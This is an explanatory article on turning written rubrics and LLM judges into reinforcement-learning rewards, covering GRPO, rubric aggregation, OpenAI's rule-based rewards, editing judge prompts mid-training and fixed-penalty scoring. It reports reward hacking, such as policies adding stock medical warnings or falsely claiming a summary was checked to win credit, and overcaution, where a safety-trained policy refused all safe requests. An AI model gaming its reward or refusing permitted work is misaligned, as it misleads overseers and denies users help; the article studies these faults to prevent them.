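# Using an LLM Judge as a Training Reward: Prompt Edits, Additive Penalties and Reward Hacking

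## How a written rubric becomes a training reward

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers first train it to predict a large amount of existing text, then often use reinforcement learning to make it a useful assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy, each answer a rollout, and the score a reward.

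For some tasks, a short program can supply the reward by checking whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. Nobody can write such a program for medical advice or an essay. Developers can instead have a second language model, the LLM judge, score the responses. They give it written instructions, called the judge prompt, and the list of criteria in those instructions is the rubric. The word comes from education, where teachers mark essays against a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output.

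### One training step

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a fairly simple example of the whole process, from written rubric to trained model. The researchers, at the training-data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on roughly 20,000 medical questions and, in separate runs, on roughly 20,000 science questions.

In each training step, the policy writes 16 answers to each question in a batch. The answers differ because the policy picks its tokens partly at random. The judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, scores each answer. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for the 16 answers to the same question, then changes the policy's parameters slightly to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. The next step starts from the changed policy. Gunjal and colleagues ran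 300 steps.

Their algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. Its central quantity is the advantage. If the policy writes $G$ answers to one question and they receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, $\bar{r}$, divided by the group's standard deviation, $s_r$, which measures how widely the rewards spread. If a judge gives four answers 9, 6, 6 and 3 points, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.1, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

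Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the first answer and lowers it for those in the last. The two middle answers don't push the update in either direction. This is crude, because a good answer may contain a bad sentence, and the algorithm reinforces that sentence too. Two mechanisms keep the policy from changing too sharply. The first compares each token's new probability with its old one, and once the ratio has passed a set limit in the favoured direction, moving it further doesn't improve the objective. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself.

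Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, a judge that scores every answer in a group two points too high does no harm. If the judge gives all the answers the same score, every difference from the mean is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. A judge prompt therefore needs to produce scores that rank answers to the same question correctly and space them sensibly.

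Dividing by the standard deviation is more contentious. In a group that scores 6, 6, 6 and 7, the last answer leads by one point, which may be only noise in the judge, yet its advantage is about +1.7, more than the 9 earned in the earlier group. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias towards questions with little variation in scores, and a variant of GRPO that drops the division. Without the division, the 7 would get an advantage of 0.75 and the 9 would get 3. The case for keeping it, which Lambert also gives, is that when only one or two answers in a group succeed, the question may be among the hardest in the set and the rare success worth reinforcing strongly. That argument is strongest when the reward is reliable, and weaker when noise can shift the judge's scores by a point.

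### Where the standard sits

GRPO works with rewards from any source. Before developers used prompted judges, the usual source for open-ended tasks was a preference reward model, a model trained on human choices between pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. It takes a question $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $r(x, y)$. The link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

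$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers score the same, the model predicts an even split. If one answer scores one point higher, the model predicts that people will choose it about 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, as in GRPO, and *DeepSeekMath* presents the group comparison as a natural fit for reward models trained on comparisons.

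The reward model's weights then encode the standard of quality. They were learned from thousands of choices, and nobody can inspect them to see how much accuracy counts relative to length. In the overview *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe lists this loss of control among the method's main drawbacks, along with the tendency of reward models to rely too heavily on length and formatting. To change the standard, a developer usually has to train the model on different comparisons.

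An LLM judge receives much of its standard as text, though how much depends on the prompt. In the simplest version that Gunjal and colleagues tried, the judge saw a question and an answer and had to rate the answer from 1 to 10, "where 1 is very poor and 10 is excellent". Almost everything about what "excellent" means came from the judge's earlier training, so the standard was still stored in model weights, in this case the judge's. A rubric puts more of the standard in the prompt, where a developer can read and change it.

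The judge still has to interpret what it reads, and its biases can affect the scores. Wolfe lists several: judges tend to favour long answers and answers they wrote themselves, they are poor at grading questions they couldn't solve, and they may bunch their scores around a few values. Bunching is a problem under GRPO because a judge that gives nearly everything a 7 produces groups full of ties, so the occasional 8 determines the whole update.

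### From written principles to rubrics

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, brought the idea of steering training with written principles to large language models. Lambert calls it the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in this kind of training. Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of principles, called the constitution. First, a model criticised and revised its own answers using the principles, and the revised answers became training examples. Then a model compared pairs of answers against the principles and picked the better one. These picks replaced human choices, and the rest of the process stayed the same. The written principles therefore shaped the reward indirectly, through the weights of a preference model trained on those picks.

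Other researchers soon removed that intermediate step. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), Kwon and colleagues told GPT-3 what a user wanted and used its verdicts as rewards for agents that played simple games, including a negotiation game. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee and colleagues at Google tried a direct version for language models, in which a prompted model rated each answer during training and the rating was the reward.

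Rubrics written for individual questions came later, with Lambert placing their rise in late 2024 and 2025. By then, reinforcement learning on checkable answers had produced large gains in mathematics and code, and researchers wanted something nearly as checkable for other tasks. *Rubrics as Rewards* is part of that work.

### Separate verdicts or one overall score

Gunjal and colleagues gave language models a reference answer for every training question and had them write a rubric from it, usually with 7 to 20 criteria. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The textbook formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends a cautious start of about 150. Two of the rubric's seven criteria are "essential": applying the formula correctly and recommending about 150. Three are "important":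 explaining why the first dose is only partial, showing the steps, and using the patient's data. An "optional" criterion credits interpreting one blood value, and a "pitfall" criterion covers failing to mention the danger of correcting the acidity too fast.

There are two ways to get from such a list to one number. With explicit aggregation, the judge decides on each criterion separately, yes or no, and a formula adds up the results:

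$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.8 for pitfalls, which they phrased positively so that avoiding the fault earned credit (other schemes subtract points for faults). With implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole list and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which the system rescales to lie between 0 and 1. How the criteria trade off is then up to the judge.

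An answer to the bicarbonate question could apply the formula, use the patient's data and interpret the blood value, then recommend the full 780 at once. If it met none of the other criteria, it would still score 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.0 out of a possible 5.2, a reward of 0.38, for advice that could hurt someone. Adding up the criteria lets small merits make up for a grave error. A judge giving an overall score can award a 1 because of the dose alone, but nobody can see afterwards which criterion moved the score.

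The experiments compared both methods with plain judge scores on two tests. HealthBench-1k has 1,000 health-related prompts, and a model grades the answers against criteria that physicians wrote. GPQA-Diamond has hard multiple-choice science questions, and its results are averages over four runs.

| Training reward | HealthBench-1k | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B as released) | 8.2% | 30.3% |
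| Plain judge score, 1 to 10 | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Judge score with a reference answer in view | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Same generic rubric for every question | 24.7% | 34.9% |
| Separate verdicts, rubrics by o3-mini | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Separate verdicts, rubrics by GPT-4o | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| One overall score, rubrics by o3-mini | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| One overall score, rubrics by GPT-4o | 31.9% | 36.6% |

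The best rubric reward beat the plain judge score by a relative 28% on the health test and 13% on the science test. In the later ICLR version of the paper, Gunjal and colleagues reported best gains of 31% and 7%. The health result looks solid, though HealthBench is also graded by rubric, which may favor a policy trained on rubrics. The science result is less certain because the 4.5-point gap is about the size of the standard deviation across the winning method's four runs.

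In the same table, a generic rubric, with the same few criteria for every question (correct, complete, concise, helpful), did no better on the health test than no rubric. A judge given the reference answer did about as well as one given a question-specific rubric. Since the models that wrote the rubrics had seen those reference answers, much of the gain probably comes from information about the right answer rather than from the checklist form. A further experiment supports this by comparing rubrics that o3-mini, another OpenAI model, wrote with and without access to reference answers. Policies trained on the rubrics written with access scored 35.9% on the health test, against 32.4% for those written without.

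Rubrics seem to help weak judges. Gunjal and colleagues repeated the medical training with four judges, each with and without rubrics. With the smallest judge, Qwen-7B-Instruct, adding a rubric raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. The score barely changed with a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family, going from 24.9% to 25.0%, and rose from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini. Having the judge give one overall score worked better than having it give a separate verdict on each criterion, for both sets of rubrics and on both tests. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the judge's freedom to weigh the criteria differently for each question. They tried only one simple set of fixed weights, so the result is stronger evidence against those weights than against summing verdicts in general.

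### Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a model's reward goes up during training while the quality it was meant to measure stays flat or falls. Similarly, if a call centre pays bonuses for short calls, some staff will hang up on customers with difficult problems, so the average call gets shorter and the service gets worse. Reward hacking can happen without any intention to cheat. The policy produces many answers, some of them get high scores from the judge for a bad reason, and the update makes answers of that kind more common.

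Lambert gives two examples from preference reward models. Policies learn to write long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, or to repeat rare tokens that the reward model overrates. He ties both to Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He also distinguishes the problem from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward may score just as well on new questions, because it has learned what generally earns a high score.

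Reward hacking is hard to detect from the training reward alone, because the reward typically keeps climbing while real quality rises for a time, levels off and then declines. Researchers therefore check the policy with an evaluator that isn't used to compute the reward, such as human raters or a reference judge (a stronger model used only for evaluation).

Wolfe expects detailed rubrics to lower the risk of reward hacking because they make the judge's scoring more reliable. That is plausible for faults such as favoring long answers, but a policy can also exploit each criterion separately. For example, it can meet the criterion about the danger of correcting too fast by adding a stock warning to every answer about bicarbonate, whatever dose it recommends. A developer who notices this can at least find the sentence in the rubric that rewards the warning and rewrite it.

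## Changing the judge's instructions instead of collecting preferences: OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Suppose the developer of the medical rubric notices that the policy adds its stock warning to every answer about bicarbonate, including those that recommend the full 780 milliequivalents at once. The developer could address this by adding one sentence to the judge prompt, saying that the warning earns no credit when the recommended first dose is the full amount. The judge can apply that sentence without further training because it learned what doses, warnings and recommendations are in its original training. Answers with this fault then lose credit from the next training step on.

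The judge's reward is a function $J(x, y, p)$ of the question $x$, the answer $y$ and the judge prompt $p$. Editing $p$ changes the reward function for all answers at once, including kinds nobody has labelled. A preference reward model $r_\theta(x, y)$ has weights $\theta$ but takes no prompt. To make the same correction, developers would need people to choose between pairs in which one answer has the warning and the wrong dose and the other has the right dose and no warning. They would then have to refit the model on those choices. The refitted model might still learn something else from the pairs, such as to reward short answers, if the answers with the right dose happened to be shorter.

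*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem of this kind at OpenAI. Annotators who knew the company's safety policy rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7. The resulting comparisons made up only 1% of the data on which researchers trained a reward model. The first model they trained with this reward model refused every safe request in the evaluation set. Too few of the comparisons for safe requests included a refusal as the bad answer, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful replies.

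The researchers discovered this only after the reinforcement learning run had finished. To fix it without further annotation, they replaced one weak answer to each safe prompt with a refusal from a handmade list of about 50, then trained a second reward model on the changed data. A judge with a written rule against refusing safe requests would have given these refusals lower scores as soon as the policy produced them.

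### From propositions to a reward

Mu and colleagues built their alternative around propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer. Examples are that the answer contains a short apology, that it includes a statement that the model can't comply, that it contains criticism of the user, or that it provides at least part of what the user asked for. Which of these are desirable depends on the request. An apology followed by a refusal is ideal for a malware request but wrong for a question about how to kill a Python process. The example policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigned each request one of three responses: a brief refusal, a more empathetic refusal for someone at risk of self-harm, or full compliance.

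The judge was a large language model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not given safety training, which made it more precise at labelling disallowed content. For each proposition, it received a prompt with instructions and a few examples, and it could answer only "yes" or "no". The system recorded the probability the judge gave to "yes". Rules then combined these into probabilities for five classes of answer, from "ideal" down to "disallowed". If the judge gave 0.9 to the apology, 0.95 to the refusal and 0.8 to the absence of judgmental language, the system multiplied them to get about 0.68 for an ideal refusal, then rescaled the scores so that the five classes summed to 1.

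Depending on the type of response, this produced 18 to 23 numbers, or features, per answer. The full reward added a weighted sum of them to the score of an ordinary preference reward model:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x, y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, \phi_i(x, y)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a feature and $w_i$ is its weight. The term $R_{\text{rm}}$ comes from a reward model that OpenAI trained only on human rankings of helpfulness, with no examples of unsafe requests. It covers everything the propositions leave out, such as the quality of a compliant answer.

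The weights came from a small fitting procedure. For each of about 6,700 safety-related prompts, a language model wrote four answers to order: typically one ideal answer, two with random faults such as a judgmental tone, and one that broke the policy. Because the researchers had specified the faults, they knew the correct ranking without asking anyone. They chose the weights to minimise a hinge loss, which for a better answer $a$ and a worse answer $b$ is

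$$\max\big(0, \; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x, b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x, a)\big)$$

The loss is zero if the better answer leads by at least one point, and otherwise equals the shortfall. If the helpfulness model gives 3 points to working malware and 1 to a clean refusal, the rule part must favour the refusal by at least 3 points for it to lead by one overall. Fitting therefore adjusts the strength of the rules to the reward model they have to correct. With so few weights, fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

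### Results against human feedback

Mu and colleagues trained policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO modifies. They trained one policy with only the helpfulness data, one with the corrected human safety data as well, and one with the rules. Researchers on the team labelled answers without knowing which model had written them. The last column below comes from a separate test, in which Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 scored answers to unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations.

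| Policy | Avoids unsafe content | Doesn't refuse safe requests | F1 | Safe on real unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 85.7% |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 98.8% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 95.2% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, and it treats an unsafe answer and a needless refusal as equally bad. The policy trained with rule-based rewards has the best F1. A developer who cared much more about unsafe content would pick the policy trained on human data, which was safer on both tests but refused 15% of safe requests. The first version of that human dataset had produced a policy that refused everything, so some of the remaining caution may come from how this particular data was collected. That makes the comparison weaker evidence about human feedback in general.

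Adding the rules to already flawed reward models, without relabelling their old data, was a more direct test of editing. The rules cut needless refusals by 16% when added to the reward model trained on human safety data. When added to one trained on outdated safety data, they cut needless refusals by 10% and also made the policy safer.

### What the rules still needed

The method still relied on a good deal of human evidence. People wrote the safety policy and ranked the answers used to train the helpfulness model. When the researchers dropped that model's score on safety prompts and used the rules alone, needless refusals rose slightly. They also labelled 518 synthetic answers by hand, proposition by proposition, to check whether the judge was applying its prompts correctly.

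The researchers needed these labels because only some judges already understand the words in their prompts. The largest model, comparable in size to GPT-4, evaluated the propositions with 93.6% accuracy on average. Three smaller models scored 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8%, the last worse than a coin flip. Policies trained with weaker judges refused more safe requests. For each proposition, the researchers ran the prompt on the labelled answers, read the mistakes and reworded the prompt, often repeating this several times.

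For comparison, OpenAI cut the human safety data down to 518 answers and trained a reward model on them. The resulting policy was slightly worse than the rule-based one on both safety and needless refusals. Different people labelled the two sets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a few hundred labels are more useful for checking a written rule than for training a reward model to infer it.

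### Editing the prompt by hand

The same cycle works in the middle of a training run, after the policy has found something the judge overrates. A developer can carry it out by hand:

1. Pause training and read the rollouts with the highest rewards, looking for features that many of them share and a good answer wouldn't need.
2. Name the fault narrowly enough that two readers would agree on whether an answer has it. "Padding" is too loose, while "restates the question before answering it" is about right.
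3. Write the criterion, with an example that has the fault and a similar one that doesn't.
4. Score the saved rollouts again with the old and new prompts, and read the answers whose rank changed most.
5. Compare the new verdicts with human labels on answers that played no part in writing the criterion. Count the faults the judge missed and the good answers it wrongly marked down.
6. Resume training, using the new prompt for every answer.

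Most edits will probably make the rubric stricter. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compared model-written rubrics with human-revised versions on 200 training examples. The revised rubrics were generally harsher, which suggests that people mainly tightened criteria that were too permissive or too vague.

Training can continue through many such changes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a creative-writing run that starts with one criterion, whether the story does what the prompt asked, and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. Plot and character come early, and narrative voice and originality come last. The researchers planned these additions in advance rather than making them to fix problems, but the process of changing the rubric and continuing to train is the same.

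It may be better to resume from an earlier copy of the policy than from the latest one. If all 16 answers in a group now contain the fault and the new criterion lowers each by the same amount, the differences from the mean don't change, and GRPO gets no push away from the fault. An earlier copy still produces some answers without it. (Other developers leave the rewriting to a second model, or retrain a reward model on the faults they discover.)

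### Scores before and after an edit

Adding a criterion to the prompt changes what the judge's scores measure. Suppose that, with the old prompt, the judge gives four answers to the bicarbonate question scores of 9, 7, 7 and 5. The first answer contains the stock warning and the dangerous dose. With the edited prompt, the judge gives the same answers scores of 3, 6, 6 and 5.

| Answer | Old score | Minus the mean | New score | Minus the mean |
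|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock warning, full dose at once | 9 | +2 | 3 | −2 |
| Cautious dose, clear steps | 7 | 0 | 6 | +1 |
| Cautious dose, brief | 7 | 0 | 6 | +1 |
| Correct formula, no recommendation | 5 | −2 | 5 | 0 |

The average reward falls from 7 to 5 although the answers are identical. On a training chart, the edit would look like a sudden drop in quality, and the later climb back to 7 wouldn't mean that the policy had only returned to its earlier quality. To compare the policy before and after the edit, a developer has to score both sets of answers with the same prompt, preferably using a reference judge.

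GRPO still works after the change because it only compares answers within the same group. Once all four answers are scored with the new prompt, the group mean changes too, and the dangerous answer goes from most reinforced to most discouraged. This would fail if a group mixed scores from both prompts. If the dangerous answer kept its old 9 while the others got their new scores, it would be 2.5 points above the mean, and the update would reinforce the fault that the edit was supposed to remove.

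Editing the rubric requires more care with PPO, because PPO compares each reward with a learned prediction that is still based on the old scores. If the new rubric is harsher, good answers can score below the prediction until it adjusts. When the reward is a sum, as in OpenAI's method, a harsher rubric can also shift the balance between the judge and the helpfulness model, which is a reason to refit the weights after an edit.

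### Does better wording make a better judge?

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) provides evidence that adding a well-chosen sentence to the judge's prompt can help. Lail and Markham used RewardBench 2, a test in which a judge scores four answers to each prompt from 1 to 10 and must score the correct one strictly higher than the others. A judge's task in GRPO is similar. They added one category-specific sentence to the standard prompt; for mathematics, they told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. They fixed these sentences before collecting any results, so they couldn't tune them to the test.

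With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the extra sentence raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7% over 1,753 examples. Accuracy rose by 12 points on mathematics and 3.3 points on safety. The changes were within the margin of error for factual accuracy, relevance, and following precise formatting instructions, where accuracy went from 34.0% to 32.1%. The existing prompt already asked for accuracy and relevance in general terms, so a sentence repeating that may have added little.

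Asking the same judge eight times and averaging the scores raised accuracy much more, to 81.5%, partly because averaging breaks ties, which fell from 20.4% of examples to 4.5%. Both changes together reached 83.6%, and a smaller, cheaper model with the same two changes did best, at 85.8%. When a judge's scores vary from call to call, rewording the rubric again may be a poor use of time. Three calls gave most of the benefit of averaging, which matters in training because each extra call adds to the compute needed to score every rollout.

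*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on automated systems that rewrite prompts, describes a less encouraging case. One judge rated code quality from 1 to 5. After its prompt was tuned on 15 directories that senior engineers had scored, its ratings exactly matched theirs 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched the reference scores 51.9% of the time. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39.

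This looks like overfitting, with wording that suited a handful of examples and little else. But people had scored only the original 15 examples, and a model calibrated to their scores had labelled the other 39, so some of the drop may be disagreement between two models. Either way, 80% on the examples used for tuning was a poor guide to how the judge would do on others, and a developer needs a separate set of human labels to measure that.

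Wahi also reports six rounds of attempts to improve this judge. In one earlier case, the judge had given a service 4 out of 5 for robustness even though a memory leak would eventually crash it, while a human expert gave it 1. Tighter definitions, score caps for known kinds of leak and instructions to verify each claim left agreement between 42.6% and 46.3%, no better than with the original prompt. The researchers then made the judge write its reasons before its score, without changing the rubric, and agreement rose to 51.9%. Wahi concludes that improvements from changing the rubric's content plateau, while structural constraints work.

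These numbers are too small to support all of those conclusions. With 54 repositories, the four unsuccessful rounds differ from the starting point by at most two matches, and the successful one beats it by three. A cap on scores for memory leaks can help only with repositories that have them, so even a good criterion might barely change the total. Testing the edited criterion on answers that have the fault and on similar ones that don't would be more informative.

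Exact agreement is also a questionable target for a training judge. A judge that scored every answer one point too high would never agree exactly with the experts, but its scores would work as well as theirs for GRPO training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that a judge's accuracy and its usefulness in training don't always improve together. Finer rating scales often led to better-trained policies without consistently making the judge more accurate, perhaps because they let the judge separate answers that would tie on a coarse scale. The last check on an edit is therefore a short training run, followed by human or reference-judge comparisons of the resulting answers.

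### When the judge prefers the wrong writing

A developer can only write a rule against a fault that someone has noticed. Mu and colleagues expected rules to be harder to apply to subjective work, such as a high-quality essay. Researchers at Meta published evidence of this difficulty in September 2026 and a full account the following month. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section from published computer science papers and had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of about the same length. When the same two models compared the replacements with the originals, they preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. Under a rubric that GPT-5.6 had helped design, the replacement scored higher every time.

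Those rubrics were long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. They rewarded a section for summarising the whole paper and penalised the human authors for deliberately leaving out details. The judge could apply each criterion as written and still push a policy towards worse writing.

Li and colleagues corrected the rubrics without collecting new annotations. They assumed that the expert-written section was better than the model-written one and used each pair as a training example. One model wrote rubrics from a set of general instructions. A second model received those instructions, the gap between the average scores of expert-written and model-written sections, and the cases where the judge had preferred the model-written section. It then revised the instructions to widen the gap based on real differences in quality. A length limit forced it to consolidate criteria rather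 than keep adding new ones.

They used 8 papers for these revisions and 5 others for validation. On the validation papers, the human sections initially scored 4.2 points below the model's, but scored 2.76 points above them at the best iteration. The revised rubrics rewarded selection, economy and keeping to the section's purpose. The improvement on unseen papers is a good sign, though five papers is a small sample.

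The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on sections from 561 papers, using a much larger Qwen model as the judge. They did two rounds of rubric revision and training, then produced a third set of rubrics for evaluation only. A separate judge, GPT-5.6, scored the results on a scale where the human originals get 10. Training raised the policy's score from 8.4 to 9.6 on the third set, level with Claude 5.5 Opus, and from 8.1 to 11.3 on the first set, which the policy had trained against. A score above the human originals may mean that the policy had begun to fit the rubric more closely than the quality it was meant to measure.

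Results on the second set show that such rubrics may not transfer well. GPT-5.6 ranked eight of the ten models, including the original Qwen3.5-27B, above the human authors. The researchers had revised that set to expose the faults of one policy, and it evidently didn't capture what experts do better than other models.

Human readers preferred the trained policy to the untrained Qwen model by 16 to 2 in blind comparisons on the researchers' own papers. They also preferred it by 19 to 1 for continuing stories, where the researchers repeated the method with novels as the expert examples. As Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out, these 38 human judgments are weak support for the claim by Jason Weston, one of the researchers, to have solved the problem of "AI slop". Because the comparisons were only with the untrained model, they also can't show how much of the gain came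 from the revised rubrics and how much would have come from training on an ordinary one.

The method did poorly on Wikipedia articles. Training raised the policy's score from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 reached 8.9. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the training judge. Even with the expert-aligned rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B as a judge preferred model writing to human writing for stories and Wikipedia, while stronger judges preferred the human writing. Gaps in the policy's factual knowledge may also have contributed, since it had to write each section from just a title and a heading.

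### The human evidence that remains

A judge may recognise every quality in a rubric but weigh them differently from the people it stands in for. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare pairs of answers overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. When two judges disagreed on the overall winner, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. That analysis excluded two judges with a strong bias towards answers in one position. The result supports the idea that judges already understand most of the words in a rubric. Agreement was much higher for harmfulness (91.5%) than for factual accuracy (64.2%), so OpenAI had picked a favourable area for its rules.

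A rubric that lists clarity and detail leaves their relative weight to the judge. Cao and colleagues instead fitted the weights to reference labels, some of which were human preferences, and left the attribute judgments unchanged. Mu and colleagues did something similar with propositions. With the same six attributes, fitted weights matched the labels better than a written rubric for three of four judges and about equally well for the fourth. With 256 labels from each data source, fitting all 87 weights improved accuracy by 1.7 to 4.1 points over the unadapted judges and was more accurate than fine-tuning the judges on the same labels. With the full training set, fine-tuning was more accurate for three of the four judges.

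Editing the judge's instructions therefore saves a developer from collecting new human preferences whenever the standard changes, provided someone can state the change and the judge can recognise it. The developer still needs people to notice what has gone wrong, and labels on new answers to check that the judge applies the new wording as intended. When nobody can put a trade-off into words, such as how much detail an introduction should leave out, preference labels or examples of expert work are still the best available evidence.

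## Subtracting fixed penalties to make scores more consistent

Once a developer has named the faults in a rubric, something has to settle how much each one costs. A judge that gives a holistic score, a single overall number, settles it afresh for every answer. With additive penalties, the developer settles it once. Every answer starts from the same base score, the judge reports which of the named faults it contains, and a program subtracts a fixed number of points for each:

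$$S(x, y) = \text{clip}\Big(B - \sum_{j=1}^{k} d_j \, v_j(x, y), \; L, \; U\Big)$$

Here $B$ is the base, $d_j$ is the deduction for fault $j$, and $v_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that fault and 0 otherwise. The clip keeps the result between a floor $L$ and a ceiling $U$. If the floor is 0, an answer that starts at 10 and has 12 points of deductions scores 0.

The weighted checklist that Gunjal and colleagues tested is nearly the same as subtracting fixed penalties. Adding $w_j$ points for each criterion an answer meets ranks answers in the same order as starting from full marks and subtracting $w_j$ for each criterion it fails. But their checklists mostly cover what a good answer to one particular question should include, while penalties are usually for faults that could appear in any answer.

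### Where the steadiness comes from

To give an answer one overall score, a judge has to find the faults, decide how serious each one is, weigh them against the answer's merits and turn the result into a number. Any of these steps can come out differently on the next call. With fixed penalties, only the judge's yes-or-no verdicts on the faults can vary, because the size of each penalty is constant and code subtracts them.

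Suppose the same answer goes to the judge many times, and the judge reports fault $j$ with probability $p_j$. If its errors on different faults are independent, the variance of the score before clipping is

$$\text{Var}(S) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} d_j^2 \, p_j (1 - p_j)$$

The term $p_j(1 - p_j)$ is zero when the judge always gives the same verdict, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when both verdicts are equally likely. It is multiplied by the square of the deduction, so one inconsistent verdict on a 3-point fault adds as much variance as nine equally inconsistent verdicts on 1-point faults. The largest penalties therefore deserve the most careful wording.

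The formula doesn't guarantee an improvement. Suppose the deductions are 3, 2 and 1, and the judge's verdict on each fault differs from its usual verdict 10% of the time. The variance is 14 × 0.09 = 1.26, so the standard deviation is about 1.1 points. A holistic judge that gives 7 half the time and 8 the other half has a standard deviation of 0.5. To match that, the judge with the penalty list would have to differ from its usual verdicts only about 2% of the time. Fixed deductions give steadier scores when the faults are easy to recognise, but can give less steady scores otherwise.

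Errors also often occur together. A judge that misreads a passage may report both an invented fact and a missing decision as a result. Each pair of faults then adds $2 d_j d_k \text{Cov}(v_j, v_k)$ to the variance. If all three verdicts in the example always erred together, the standard deviation would rise from 1.1 to 1.8 points. Errors can also offset each other. If the judge always penalises a dubious sentence, but sometimes as an invented fact and sometimes as padding, the score varies by 2 points. It would vary by 4 if the judge sometimes applied both penalties and sometimes neither.

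Asking about each fault in a separate call removes some of this correlation, although a passage that causes an error in one call may cause errors in all of them. Averaging several independent calls divides the variance by the number of calls. Another option is to replace the hard 0 or 1 with the judge's probability of "yes", as Mu and colleagues did for OpenAI's rules. A 60% probability of a 3-point fault then subtracts 1.8 points on every call.

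### Four meeting summaries

For example, a policy might summarise meetings from transcripts. Each summary starts at 10 and loses 3 points for an invented fact, 2 for leaving out a decision and 1 for padding. If four summaries of one meeting score 10, 9, 7 and 5, the mean is 7.75 and the standard deviation is 1.92.

The first summary ends by assuring the reader that someone has checked every point against the recording. The policy never had a recording, but no penalty covers this, so the summary gets full marks. The developer adds a 2-point penalty for an unsupported claim of having been checked. (Developers have added penalties like this in the middle of training runs for counselling and story writing, and in other experiments a penalty made the policy worse.)

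| Summary | Faults | Score | Advantage | New score | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unsupported claim of checking | 10 | +1.17 | 8 | +0.51 |
| B | Padding | 9 | +0.65 | 9 | +1.18 |
| C | Invented fact | 7 | −0.39 | 7 | −0.17 |
| D | Invented fact, missing decision | 5 | −1.43 | 5 | −1.52 |

The new mean is 7.25 and the new standard deviation is 1.48. Summary B, which is padded but honest, now gets the strongest reinforcement. The scores of B, C and D haven't changed, whereas editing the holistic prompt in the bicarbonate example also changed the scores of answers without the fault. If the old verdicts stay the same, a developer can calculate the effect of a new penalty by reusing them and asking the judge only one new question about each answer.

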